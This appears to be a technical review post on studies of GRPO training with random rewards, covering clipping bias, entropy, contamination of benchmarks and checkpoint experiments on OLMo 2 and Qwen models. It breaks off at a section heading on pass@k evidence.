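If coin tosses give four answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, GRPO updates the model just as it would if a checker had found the first and last answers correct. Random rewards therefore change the model about as much as accurate ones. With 16 answers per problem, a group contributes nothing to the update only if all 16 tosses match, which has a 1 in 32,768 chance of happening.

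A reward assigned by coin flip has no consistent direction. The advantages in a group always add up to zero and every answer has the same chance of a reward, so the expected advantage of each answer is zero.

A model can change even when its average update is zero, because the individual updates add up to a random walk, which tends to end some distance from where it began. A random walk could improve a model by luck, but it could just as easily damage it. At every reward probability above zero, however, Shao and colleagues saw the score wander randomly for a period, then climb and stay high, which luck alone would not explain well.

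### The clipped objective

GRPO collects a batch of answers and then updates the model several times before collecting more. To stop the model from moving too far on old answers, it tracks a ratio for each token:

r = token's probability under the current model ÷ its probability under the model that wrote the answer

Training then adjusts the parameters to increase the average, over all tokens, of

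min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the answer's advantage and ε is the clip ratio, which Shao and colleagues set to 0.2. The clip function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2.

If A is +1, the expression grows with r until r reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so training stops pushing the token's probability up. If A is −1, the expression grows as r falls to 0.8 and then stays flat. Because the expression takes the minimum, each limit applies in only one direction. For example, a token with A = −1 and r = 1.3 contributes −1.3, not −1.2, so training still pushes its probability down.

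| Advantage | r below 0.8 | r between 0.8 and 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Push up | Push up | No push |
| Negative | No push | Push down | Push down |
| Average over coin tosses | Push up | No push | Push down |

Between the clipping limits, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average. Outside them, clipping leaves only the pushes that move the token back towards its old probability. Shao and colleagues call this the clipping bias. In their derivation, the average push outside the limits has strength μ, which is the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage. Without clipping, the average push would be zero everywhere.

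At the first update on a new batch, r is 1, so clipping has no effect. The main experiments split each batch of 1,024 answers into eight equal parts and used one part for each update. By the eighth update, the previous seven had changed the model, so r could cross a clipping limit for some tokens.

### Why likely tokens have an advantage

The limits are proportional to a token's old probability, so they treat likely and unlikely tokens differently:

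| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The token at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, because that limit is above 1. Clipping can therefore raise its probability after a fall but can never lower it. The same is true of any token that starts above about 0.83. A token at 0.50 can reach either limit, and one at 0.02 reaches its upper limit after gaining less than half a percentage point.

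The DAPO reinforcement learning paper had already noted this asymmetry in training with truthful rewards. In the passage that Interconnects quotes, it argues that the upper limit restricts how much unlikely "exploration" tokens can gain in probability, and it proposes raising that limit. Shao and colleagues extend the argument to random rewards. They conjecture that, over many updates, clipping makes the model favor what it already tends to do even more. This helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its most common approach, code reasoning, is also its more accurate one. Llama models and OLMo2-7B write no code, so clipping cannot strengthen that habit in them.

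Qwen2.5-7B fits this account less well. It usually wrote code and was less accurate when it did, so strengthening its most common behaviour should have lowered its accuracy, but random rewards raised it. Code reasoning therefore can't explain this model's improvement, though some other common behaviour, such as finishing an answer without repetition, might.

Clipping bias could explain how a random reward brings out something already in the model, but it would not settle whether the gain on MATH-500 comes from skill or memory. Clipping would favour a memorised answer in the same way as a sound method, because both are likely continuations.

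### What happened without clipping

To test their conjecture, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged each update to use all 1,024 answers, or collected only enough answers for a single update. The last two methods make only one update per batch, so r stays at 1 and clipping has no effect.

The results match what the clipping explanation predicts. With clipping on, code reasoning became more frequent and the average probability of the model's tokens rose. With clipping off, the average probability stayed roughly constant, and accuracy did not reliably improve in runs of up to 650 steps.

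But two of the three methods also reduced the number of updates by a factor of eight. Those runs were stable and their scores stayed within a narrow range, possibly because they had less training. Switching clipping off in the code is the fairest comparison, and its results varied enormously with the random seed. The average showed no meaningful improvement, but some runs reached high accuracy, which shows that a model can gain from random rewards without clipping.

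In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called the mechanism a conjecture and left its details to future work. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they more confidently offer clipping bias as the explanation for the gains.

### How often clipping happens

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems, learning rate, group size and clip ratio, and recorded how often clipping took effect. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, or roughly four tokens in an answer of 4,096, and never more than 0.2%.

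They then calculated how much such rare clipping could matter by comparing the typical size of the unclipped objective with the typical size of the correction from upper clipping. For their settings, the unclipped objective was at least 17.15 times as large as the correction at the average clipping rate of 0.1%. At the maximum rate of 0.2%, the same formula gives about 12.

Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. The calculation does not quite establish this, because it compares the sizes of the two parts of the update but not their directions. Under random rewards, the larger part is noise that averages to zero, so a smaller part that always points in the same direction can eventually have a greater total effect.

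Suppose the correction has size 1 at every update and always points the same way, while the noise has size 17 and a random direction. After *n* updates, the correction has moved the model by *n* and the noise has typically moved it by 17√*n*. The correction therefore overtakes the noise after about 289 updates, and a run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400. This example favors the clipping explanation, because real corrections may not all point the same way and the real ratio is at least 17. It shows only that a ratio of 17 to 1 isn't enough to rule the explanation out.

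Experiments by Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence against clipping as the cause of the gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved in runs without clipping and could fall in runs with it. They also tried stricter clip ratios of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. If clipping caused the gains, stricter clipping should have produced them more reliably, but some runs still failed, and the successful ones reached about 70% accuracy whatever the clip ratio.

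The untrained model already scores close to that 70% on MATH-500 without a chat template. The successful runs may therefore have ended at the same level because they all recovered accuracy that the prompt had suppressed, whether or not clipping helped.

### Entropy can rise or fall

Chen and colleagues found that clipping had a consistent effect on entropy. With random rewards, entropy fell throughout training when clipping was on and could rise when it was off.

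Random pushes can change entropy in a consistent direction. If a model chooses between two options with equal probability, its entropy is 1 bit. Randomly multiplying or dividing the odds by 1.65 leaves one option at about 62% and the other at 38%, so the entropy falls to 0.96 bits either way. If the model instead starts at 95% and 5%, the same push leads to either 97% and 3% or 92% and 8%. The average entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.30 bits, because the push towards balance adds more entropy than the other push removes.

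Chen and colleagues calculate that, with two options, small random updates lower expected entropy when the more likely option has a probability below 82.4% and raise it when the probability is higher. They sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 training problems to apply a general version of this calculation. They estimated that the model's probabilities were uneven enough for entropy to rise on 358 of the problems. Clipping works against this rise by limiting probability gains for unlikely tokens, which would spread probability more evenly.

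This part of their work supports Shao and colleagues' observation that clipping concentrates a model's probability further on its likely outputs. The two teams disagree about whether that concentration causes the higher scores.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons to think that falling entropy does not explain the gains in accuracy. First, accuracy on MATH-500 often improved in the unclipped runs even though entropy was rising. Second, when they trained on harder problems from past AIME papers, entropy fell in the clipped runs, but accuracy fluctuated with little overall progress, and in one of those runs it declined.

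Lower entropy helps only if the model's most likely answers are correct. On easy problems, a strong model already puts most of its probability on correct solutions, so concentrating it further may be harmless or useful. On hard problems, its most likely answer may be wrong. Shao and colleagues likewise expect a gain only where a model's most common approach works well.

### The misalignment model

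Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how much harm random rewards do. Suppose that *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct. With truthful rewards, add up each correct answer's reward minus the group's mean reward. The total is *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, which measures how strongly training favours the correct answers. Random rewards usually give a smaller total, and Chen and colleagues call the shortfall damage. Its expected value is

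expected damage = *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

For a group of 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when twelve are. The researchers argue that random rewards therefore harm stronger models less and are more likely to improve them.

However, the formula for expected damage is identical to the formula for the truthful total. On average, random rewards destroy the whole signal, whatever the strength of the model:

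| Correct answers out of 16 | Total with truthful rewards | Expected damage | Average total with random rewards | Standard deviation with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |

Random rewards damage a stronger model less because it would have learned less from accurate rewards. The damage is also symmetric, so it is the same for a model with four correct answers as for one with twelve.

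A further theorem breaks the symmetry by separating rewards for wrong answers from missed rewards for correct ones. With twelve correct answers out of 16, each reward for a wrong answer adds 0.75 to the damage, and each missed reward for a correct answer adds 0.25. On average, coin flips reward two of the four wrong answers and miss six of the twelve correct ones, so each kind of mistake contributes 1.5. When most answers are correct, more of the damage comes from groups where missed rewards outnumber mistaken ones, but correct answers still get no advantage on average.

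The model is more useful for explaining stability. Its noise is greatest when half the answers are correct, and Chen and colleagues observed large swings in accuracy for language models that started near 50% and smoother training for those that started near 70%. A language model that drifts into the smoother range might tend to stay there, which would fit the high plateaus that Shao and colleagues saw. But the noise is equally low when accuracy is very low, so by the same reasoning a language model could get stuck there too.

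*Mirage or Method?* compares models and tasks and concludes that results such as gains from spurious rewards depend on whether the pretrained model already has a high pass@k on the task. We would expect this if training elicits ability the model already has, but a model that had memorized the test answers would also have a high pass@k.

### Does the Llama result rule out contamination?

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot explain the gains because random rewards also help models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Their main example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. Without clipping, it gained 11 points on MATH-500 before very large updates made its score collapse. The model also improved with clipping, which prevents such large updates.

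The paper is inconsistent about whether this model's training data included the test. Its main text states that both the base Llama model and the teacher, R1, show contamination on MATH-500, but an appendix calls the Llama and QwQ families uncontaminated because nobody had reported contamination in them. If the main text is right, the Llama gain is not evidence against contamination.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may well have been trained on the test too, but it gained less, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough for a large gain. Contamination might still be necessary, since a stronger model may be better at using what it has memorized.

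Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many AMC and AIME 2024 questions from partial prompts. This is reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' further belief that their training problems were new to Qwen2.5-Math, which they base on the absence of DeepScaleR's sources, including AMC and AIME exams, from Alibaba's list of training data. Even if the training problems were new, the model could still have memorized the MATH-500 test.

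The Llama model's starting score of 65.6% also needs checking, because it may understate the model's ability. Chen and colleagues limited its answers to 8,192 tokens during training, and models that learn from R1's solutions tend to reason at length. If the same limit cut off some answers in the test, some of the 11-point gain could come from learning to finish sooner. Testing the model as it was before this training, with a much higher limit, would show how much.

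QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B also made steady early gains when Chen and colleagues trained them on past AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not. This supports the claim that a model's strength relative to the training problems matters. But developers had already trained both stronger models to reason at length, so their gains are weak evidence of what random rewards can bring out of a base model.

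### Replications that found no consistent gain

Oertell and colleagues question whether random rewards reliably improve reasoning. With random rewards, the model's performance could rise or fall considerably under GRPO and under PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping rule. Under two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, performance stayed flat with random rewards and improved only with truthful ones.

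They also tested GRPO on a bandit problem, a simple task in which a program repeatedly chooses among a few options. GRPO drifted towards the options that the program was more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, did not. The task involved no language or mathematics, so the drift must come from the algorithm. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim that GRPO reinforces what a model already tends to do, but it does not show that the effect is large enough to explain a 21-point gain in a language model.

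Studies of faulty checkers provide another test. *Checking the Checkers* uses a simple measure of how much information an unreliable reward contains:

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected)

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. A fair coin rewards half the wrong answers and rejects half the correct ones, so its *J* is 0, where the theory predicts that the model will drift in no particular direction. The survey describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO while reversing the rewards on some of the questions. With 40% reversed, its MATH-500 score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, but with 50% reversed, the model learned nothing.

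That failure is striking because a model starting below 5% could have gained a lot from better formatting alone. The experiment reversed the rewards for whole questions instead of tossing a coin for each answer, so it isn't an exact replication. But it shows that a reward with no information on average doesn't always improve a Qwen model, even with an algorithm that normally uses clipping.

### Prompts, clipping and seeds

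The three main studies of random rewards differ in several ways. Chen and colleagues list most of the differences:

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| GRPO with clipping | Consistent gains | Some runs gain, others fail | Large changes in either direction |
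| Without clipping | No average gain, some high scores | Runs often improve | Flat under RLOO and REBEL |

Oertell and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, a quarter of what Qwen2.5-Math can handle. Their learning rate was one-fifth as large, which gave the model less chance to change in the same number of steps. These settings could explain smaller gains, but they don't explain GRPO's large swings in both directions well. Those swings look more like a sensitivity to chance.

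The prompt can also change the reported gain. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different prompts, three of the versions ended with similar scores although they had started with different ones.

Formatting doesn't fully explain the differences in score between prompts. The checker could read 78.9% of answers with the default prompt and 84.1% with the placeholder text, an increase too small to account for the placeholder text's much higher score. With the prompt from *A Sober Look*, the checker could read 93.1% of answers, but the score was 61.6%, lower than with the placeholder text.

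Chen and colleagues say that their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box and that Shao and colleagues' prompt did not. But Shao and colleagues list a default prompt with the same instruction, so this supposed difference does not convincingly explain the conflicting results. The two set-ups may still have differed in wording or layout, which can affect this model a great deal.

The only real disagreement about causes is over clipping, and there Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Both teams saw unclipped runs reach high accuracy, though results varied from run to run. Their findings differ mainly on clipped runs, which Shao's team found dependable and Chen's team did not.

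A few seeds cannot easily settle that. If clipped training succeeded only half the time, all three runs in a three-run experiment would still succeed one time in eight. With six runs, the chance that all succeed falls to 1 in 64, but a mix of successes and failures would still leave the true rate very uncertain. A decisive test would need dozens of runs with and without clipping, all using the same number of updates and the same prompt, chosen so that the untrained model already performs as well as it can.

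## Random rewards tried at successive stages of an open model's training

More experiments on Qwen2.5-Math cannot fully separate its response to random rewards from its memory of the tests. They also cannot show which part of its earlier training made it responsive, because outsiders have only the finished model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using OLMo 2, whose developer releases checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and testing it on arithmetic word problems they generated themselves.

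### An open model and new problems

OLMo2-7B's pretraining covered 3,896 billion tokens, mostly web text, and its mid-training added 50 billion tokens of selected text. Mao and colleagues gave the same further training to 25 checkpoints from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. All 37 have the same architecture and number of parameters, so differences in how they respond to this training must come from what the model had learned by each checkpoint. Comparing Qwen with Llama can't isolate the effect of learning, because the two families differ in many ways.

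The researchers generated 1,000 problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. OLMo 2 could not have memorized the answers to these problems. They are short word problems, much closer to ordinary test questions than the long sums of RandomCalculation. The model had seen problems of this type, since its mid-training text included GSM8K's training problems and similar synthetic material. That is acceptable in a test for latent skill, which has to come from some earlier practice.

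Each run had 500 steps. At each step the model wrote four answers to one problem, and GRPO updated a small set of added parameters. A checker or a fair coin decided the rewards. Every checkpoint had four runs with true rewards and eight with random ones, for a total of 444. (The random runs also had a small extra term in the training objective, so the two conditions are not perfectly matched.)

### Dormant, receptive and autodidactic checkpoints

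The table shows mean gains in percentage points for six of the checkpoints, calculated from the individual runs.

| Training so far | Score before | True rewards | Random rewards | Best random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
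| 13 billion into mid-training | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 20.0% |
| 21 billion into mid-training | 26.0% | +73.5 | +13.3 | 89.5% |
| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

Mao and colleagues describe three stages. Early in pretraining the model is "dormant", and neither true nor random rewards help. Later it is "receptive", and only true rewards help much. In mid-training they call it "autodidactic", or self-taught, because random rewards can produce large gains too.

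The model clearly changes from dormant to receptive, but its ordinary scores don't show the change. It solved 3.5% of the problems both after 462 billion tokens and after 839 billion. Training with true rewards brought the first checkpoint to an average of 5.3% and the second to 31.1%, so the model had developed something useful in between.

The result for the autodidactic stage is much less secure. The 26.8-point mean gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three. The average gain over all twelve was about 3.7 points, slightly less than at the end of pretraining. Of the 96 random-reward runs in mid-training, 56 finished below their starting score.

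Lucky runs did gain more in mid-training than in pretraining. Fifteen of the 96 runs from mid-training ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 from pretraining. Another 20 from mid-training reached 50% at an intermediate check but fell below it by the end.

Random rewards can undo an improvement as well as produce one. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues trained an early mid-training checkpoint with true rewards for 50 steps, then with random rewards for the remaining 450. Two of the five runs had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 1.0% and 3.0%. The decline at the last mid-training checkpoint also fits Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards did not help the finished OLMo2-7B.

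Results from two other models partly support the stages. In OLMo-3-7B, random rewards lowered the average score early in mid-training, but near the end they raised it from 30.0% to 47.7%. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developer searched the mid-training data for benchmark questions and removed the matches, which makes leaked questions an even less likely explanation. The much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never got past the receptive stage. At its last tested checkpoint, true rewards brought its score to 54% and 78% in two runs, while no run with random rewards ended above 7.5%.

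### What a coin toss cannot teach

Mao and colleagues propose random-reward training as a way to measure what they call reachability, the highest average score that a checkpoint can attain through some permitted kind of training within a fixed budget:

Reach(θ, B) = highest value, over permitted training methods A, of the average of J(A(θ, B))

Here θ is the starting checkpoint, B is the training budget and J is the test score. The average is over randomness in training, such as which answers the model samples. If the permitted methods are those that never use the correct answers, they include random-reward training, so its average score is a lower bound on reachability.

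The idea addresses an old objection to probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a model's internal states. A successful probe may have learned the task from the correct answers in its own training. The same objection applies to worked solutions as evidence of latent skill. A coin toss supplies no answers, as the researchers state in a theorem:

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

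R is the reward, C is whether the answer was correct, H is the training so far and X is the problem. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof compares two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Because no step uses the key, both models write the same answers, get the same rewards and receive the same updates. They end up identical, so the key cannot have influenced them.

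This guarantee covers the training but not the later choice of which run to report, because picking the run with the highest test score uses the answer key. A choice among eight runs conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is far too little to teach arithmetic, but even one bit is enough to pick a perfect model over a useless one. At 38 billion tokens into mid-training, the best of eight random-reward runs scored 82.0%, while the average was 22.5%, 1.5 points above the starting score.

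The mean is therefore the fair measure of what random rewards do, and the definition of reachability also uses an average. But many of the graphs in *Probe with Participation Trophies* plot the best run, which makes a large difference on the other two tasks. In one, the model must work out where invented people live from a list of facts about them. In mid-training, the best random-reward runs reached about 80% at three of the four checkpoints, which the researchers consider similar to the arithmetic pattern, but the mean score fell at all four, by between 7 and 37 points. On the other task, a Python programming test, the mean changed by less than three points at every mid-training checkpoint.

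Mao and colleagues also used some information about correct answers when choosing the training settings. They selected the learning rate and one other setting after 1,224 exploratory runs, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover such choices.

### Two checkpoints with the same answers and the same rewards

Chen and colleagues explain a model's response to random rewards by how often its own answers are correct. To test whether anything else matters, Mao and colleagues used one model to write the answers and trained a different model on them.

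The researchers used the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated four answers to each of 500 problems. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on both sets of answers, with the same coin tosses and the same initial values for the added parameters. They repeated this 16 times with new answers and new tosses.

| Answers written by | Learner | Score before | Mean gain | Best run |
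|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average with either set of answers. Both learners had seen the same mistakes rewarded, so the difference must come from the learners themselves and not from the quality of the answers. This makes Chen and colleagues' account incomplete but doesn't refute it, because their theory concerns models that train on their own answers.

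The statistical support is moderate. The learners' mean gains differed by 10.7 points with the mid-training answers (95% interval about 3 to 19) and by 3.9 points with the pretraining answers (95% interval −5 to 15). Only one of the six tests the researchers planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved further, up or down, than the other learner's when both used the pretraining answers.

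### Training on prompts of random tokens

With random rewards, the training problems may hardly matter. Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint on five kinds of prompt and tested it on real arithmetic problems each time. The first four kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give a final answer, while the fifth consisted entirely of random tokens. Before this training, the checkpoint scored 20.5%.

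| Training prompts | Runs | Mean score after | Best run | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Problems with their words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Exam questions on other subjects | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

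Some runs improved greatly even though their training data contained no proper mathematics problems. The gains can't have come from practising solutions or recalling answers to the training questions. The random updates must have changed how the model responds to the instruction, which also appears in the test.

Random tokens alone left the score almost unchanged, although the added parameters moved about as far from their starting values as they did with the instruction. The score changed by more than ten points, up or down, in 16 of the 32 runs with the instruction and none of the 32 without it, a difference far too large to be chance. It rose by more than ten points in only four runs with the instruction and none without it, which could easily be chance. The prompts without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer", so the experiment doesn't completely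 isolate the instruction's effect.

Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar contrast between the same two random-token conditions. Its eight runs with the instruction ended between 0% and 91.5%, with a mean gain of 6.6 points, while all its runs without the instruction ended between 43% and 51%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.9 points on average with the instruction, but one run rose from 25.5% to 64%. Random rewards can therefore produce a large gain in a Llama base model, even if such a gain is not typical.

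Mao and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues whose results are consistent with this. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when its training prompts were mathematics questions. When the prompts came from a broad collection of chat requests, the model's MATH score hardly improved and its AMC score fell.

### How much of the gain is answer format

The main checker in these experiments is lenient. It looks for a number after the requested marker, then for other signs of a final answer, and if it finds neither, it takes the last number in the response. Base models often answer a question and then invent another one, so the checker may grade a number from the invented question.

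Mao and colleagues rescored the identical-answer experiment, ignoring everything after the next "Question:". This raised the starting score of the pretraining checkpoint, which had seemed almost unable to do arithmetic, from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's starting score rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. If the pretraining checkpoint's score after true-reward training would be the same under this rule, its 79.5-point gain shrinks to about 40 points, and the rest came from learning to stop after answering.

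Under the new scoring rule, the two checkpoints still responded differently to random rewards. The pretraining checkpoint fell from 41.5% to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it trained on. The mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to 38.4% or 39.3%, close to where the pretraining checkpoint had started. The first few billion tokens of mid-training may have disrupted how the model answered these problems, and random updates may have sometimes reversed the disruption. The largest average gain from random rewards came just after the switch to mid-training, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the explanation is tentative because the researchers have not validated the new scoring rule.

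Random rewards did not teach the requested answer format. Under a strict checker that requires the marker on its own line, 11 of the 15 runs that had ended at 50% or higher scored zero, and the best scored 43.0%. In one example, the model was asked for Victor's change from $84 after he bought three pages at $8 each. It correctly answered $60 in a sentence that a person would accept, but it left out the marker.

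These gains thus include more correct arithmetic in the model's responses, but the model may already have been able to do that arithmetic. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers, and they suggest pass@k tests as a next step.

### Changing the mid-training

OLMo 2's mid-training introduced mathematics, question-and-answer text and a new learning-rate schedule together, so the checkpoint experiments can't show which mattered. *OctoThinker* changed the mid-training of Llama models directly and then trained them with rewards for correct answers.

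Without extra mid-training, Llama-3.2-3B responded badly to reinforcement learning. It typically began with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Under the same training, Qwen2.5-3B gradually wrote longer solutions and improved on tests of every difficulty.

The team next mid-trained copies of the Llama model on different text, using 20 billion tokens for each. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages, led to large gains in the later reinforcement learning. FineMath-4plus, another such collection, brought only marginal gains, and the repetition continued, so more mathematical text is not enough by itself. Adding long worked solutions helped further but made the reinforcement learning unstable, and the team had to raise the length limit in stages to stabilize it.

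Some of the benefit of mid-training appeared only after reinforcement learning. Models with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar scores beforehand, but the 100-billion-token model did better afterwards. Similarly, the two OLMo 2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% and then responded very differently to true rewards.

The team trained its final models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion tokens of one of three mixtures. Before reinforcement learning, the 3B model whose mixture contained long solutions averaged 23.5% on four core tests, compared with 25.5% for the model with short solutions and 27.3% for the model with both. After reinforcement learning, the long-solution model scored highest of the three and matched Qwen2.5-3B.

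This is strong evidence that mid-training can produce the responsiveness for which Qwen is known. It also makes the ability harder to call "latent", because about 30% of the long-solution mixture came from reasoning data of the kind that stronger models write, including solutions distilled from DeepSeek's models. Reinforcement learning may have brought out what the model learned from those solutions, but much of that came from other models shortly before. The team also found that question-and-answer text worked best when it resembled the tests, and some of its sources derived from GSM8K and MATH, so part of the improvement may be specific to such problems.

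Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training by starting from scratch with small models of 100 million parameters each. They used synthetic problems with a known number of arithmetic operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right. This design rules out leaked answers and lucky guesses.

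Researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied GRPO with correct rewards. On problems in that range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, the pattern expected of elicitation. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 also rose, by up to 42%, if the GRPO training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than those in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce solutions that the starting model would not find in 128 tries, provided that the starting model can already solve some of the training problems.

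A second experiment measured how much preparation the model needs. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations set in one kind of story, and added only two-operation problems set in another. When the second kind made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to that kind of story. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. The two-operation examples seem to have given the model the pieces it needed to build the long solutions, which the examples were too short to contain.

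Finally, the researchers divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the computation on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations, while a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better on problems of 15 to 20. The mid-training data were worked solutions to problems from the same 11-to-14 range used in reinforcement learning, so the models practiced the task directly. Commercial models are mid-trained on far more subjects, and the effect on any one of them is harder to predict.

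## Getting the same answers from the base model without training

If a skill is latent in a base model, the model should sometimes use it without further training. Researchers have looked for such skills by sampling a model hundreds of times, sampling it in a different way, and changing a few of its choices or parameters. Each method recovers many of the correct answers credited to reinforcement learning.

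### Hundreds of tries per problem

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on tests such as MATH-500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on AMC and AIME 2024. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples.

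The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models gained more from extra tries and overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 tries. The starting models also overtook their trained versions on programming tests and on mathematics questions with images, although these starting models had already been trained beyond the base stage.

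A made-up test of 100 problems shows how the curves can cross. These are the chances of solving each problem in one try:

| Number of problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 2% | 30% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

Training has made the model better at 60 problems and almost stopped it from solving another 20. The share of problems that each model solves at least once is then:

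| Tries | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| 16 | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 69.0% | 60.1% |
| 256 | 79.8% | 60.5% |

The trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model with one try, but 19 points lower with 256 tries. The base model did not need any new abilities in this example.

Real differences at 256 tries can be much smaller. In a controlled comparison, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They tested the resulting models on another 821 Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, and reported scores as percentages.

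| | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Six algorithms (range) | 23.8–28.1 | 67.0–69.7 | 73.5–75.6 | 96.4–97.4 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The table supports the claim that RLVR more than doubled success on one try while hardly changing which problems the model could solve in 256 tries. This is more modest than the paper's main claim, that base models solve more problems than trained models when the number of tries is large. All six trained models finish slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500, by six problems at most, and three finish slightly ahead on Omni-MATH, but these differences are small enough to count as ties. The trained model falls clearly behind only on Omni-MATH with longer training.

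Other results in the paper fit this reading. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The trained model's solutions were also about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which learned from R1's solutions, scored well above the base model at every number of tries. This is the main evidence for Yue and colleagues' view that distillation teaches new reasoning patterns.

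### What a correct answer in 256 tries can prove

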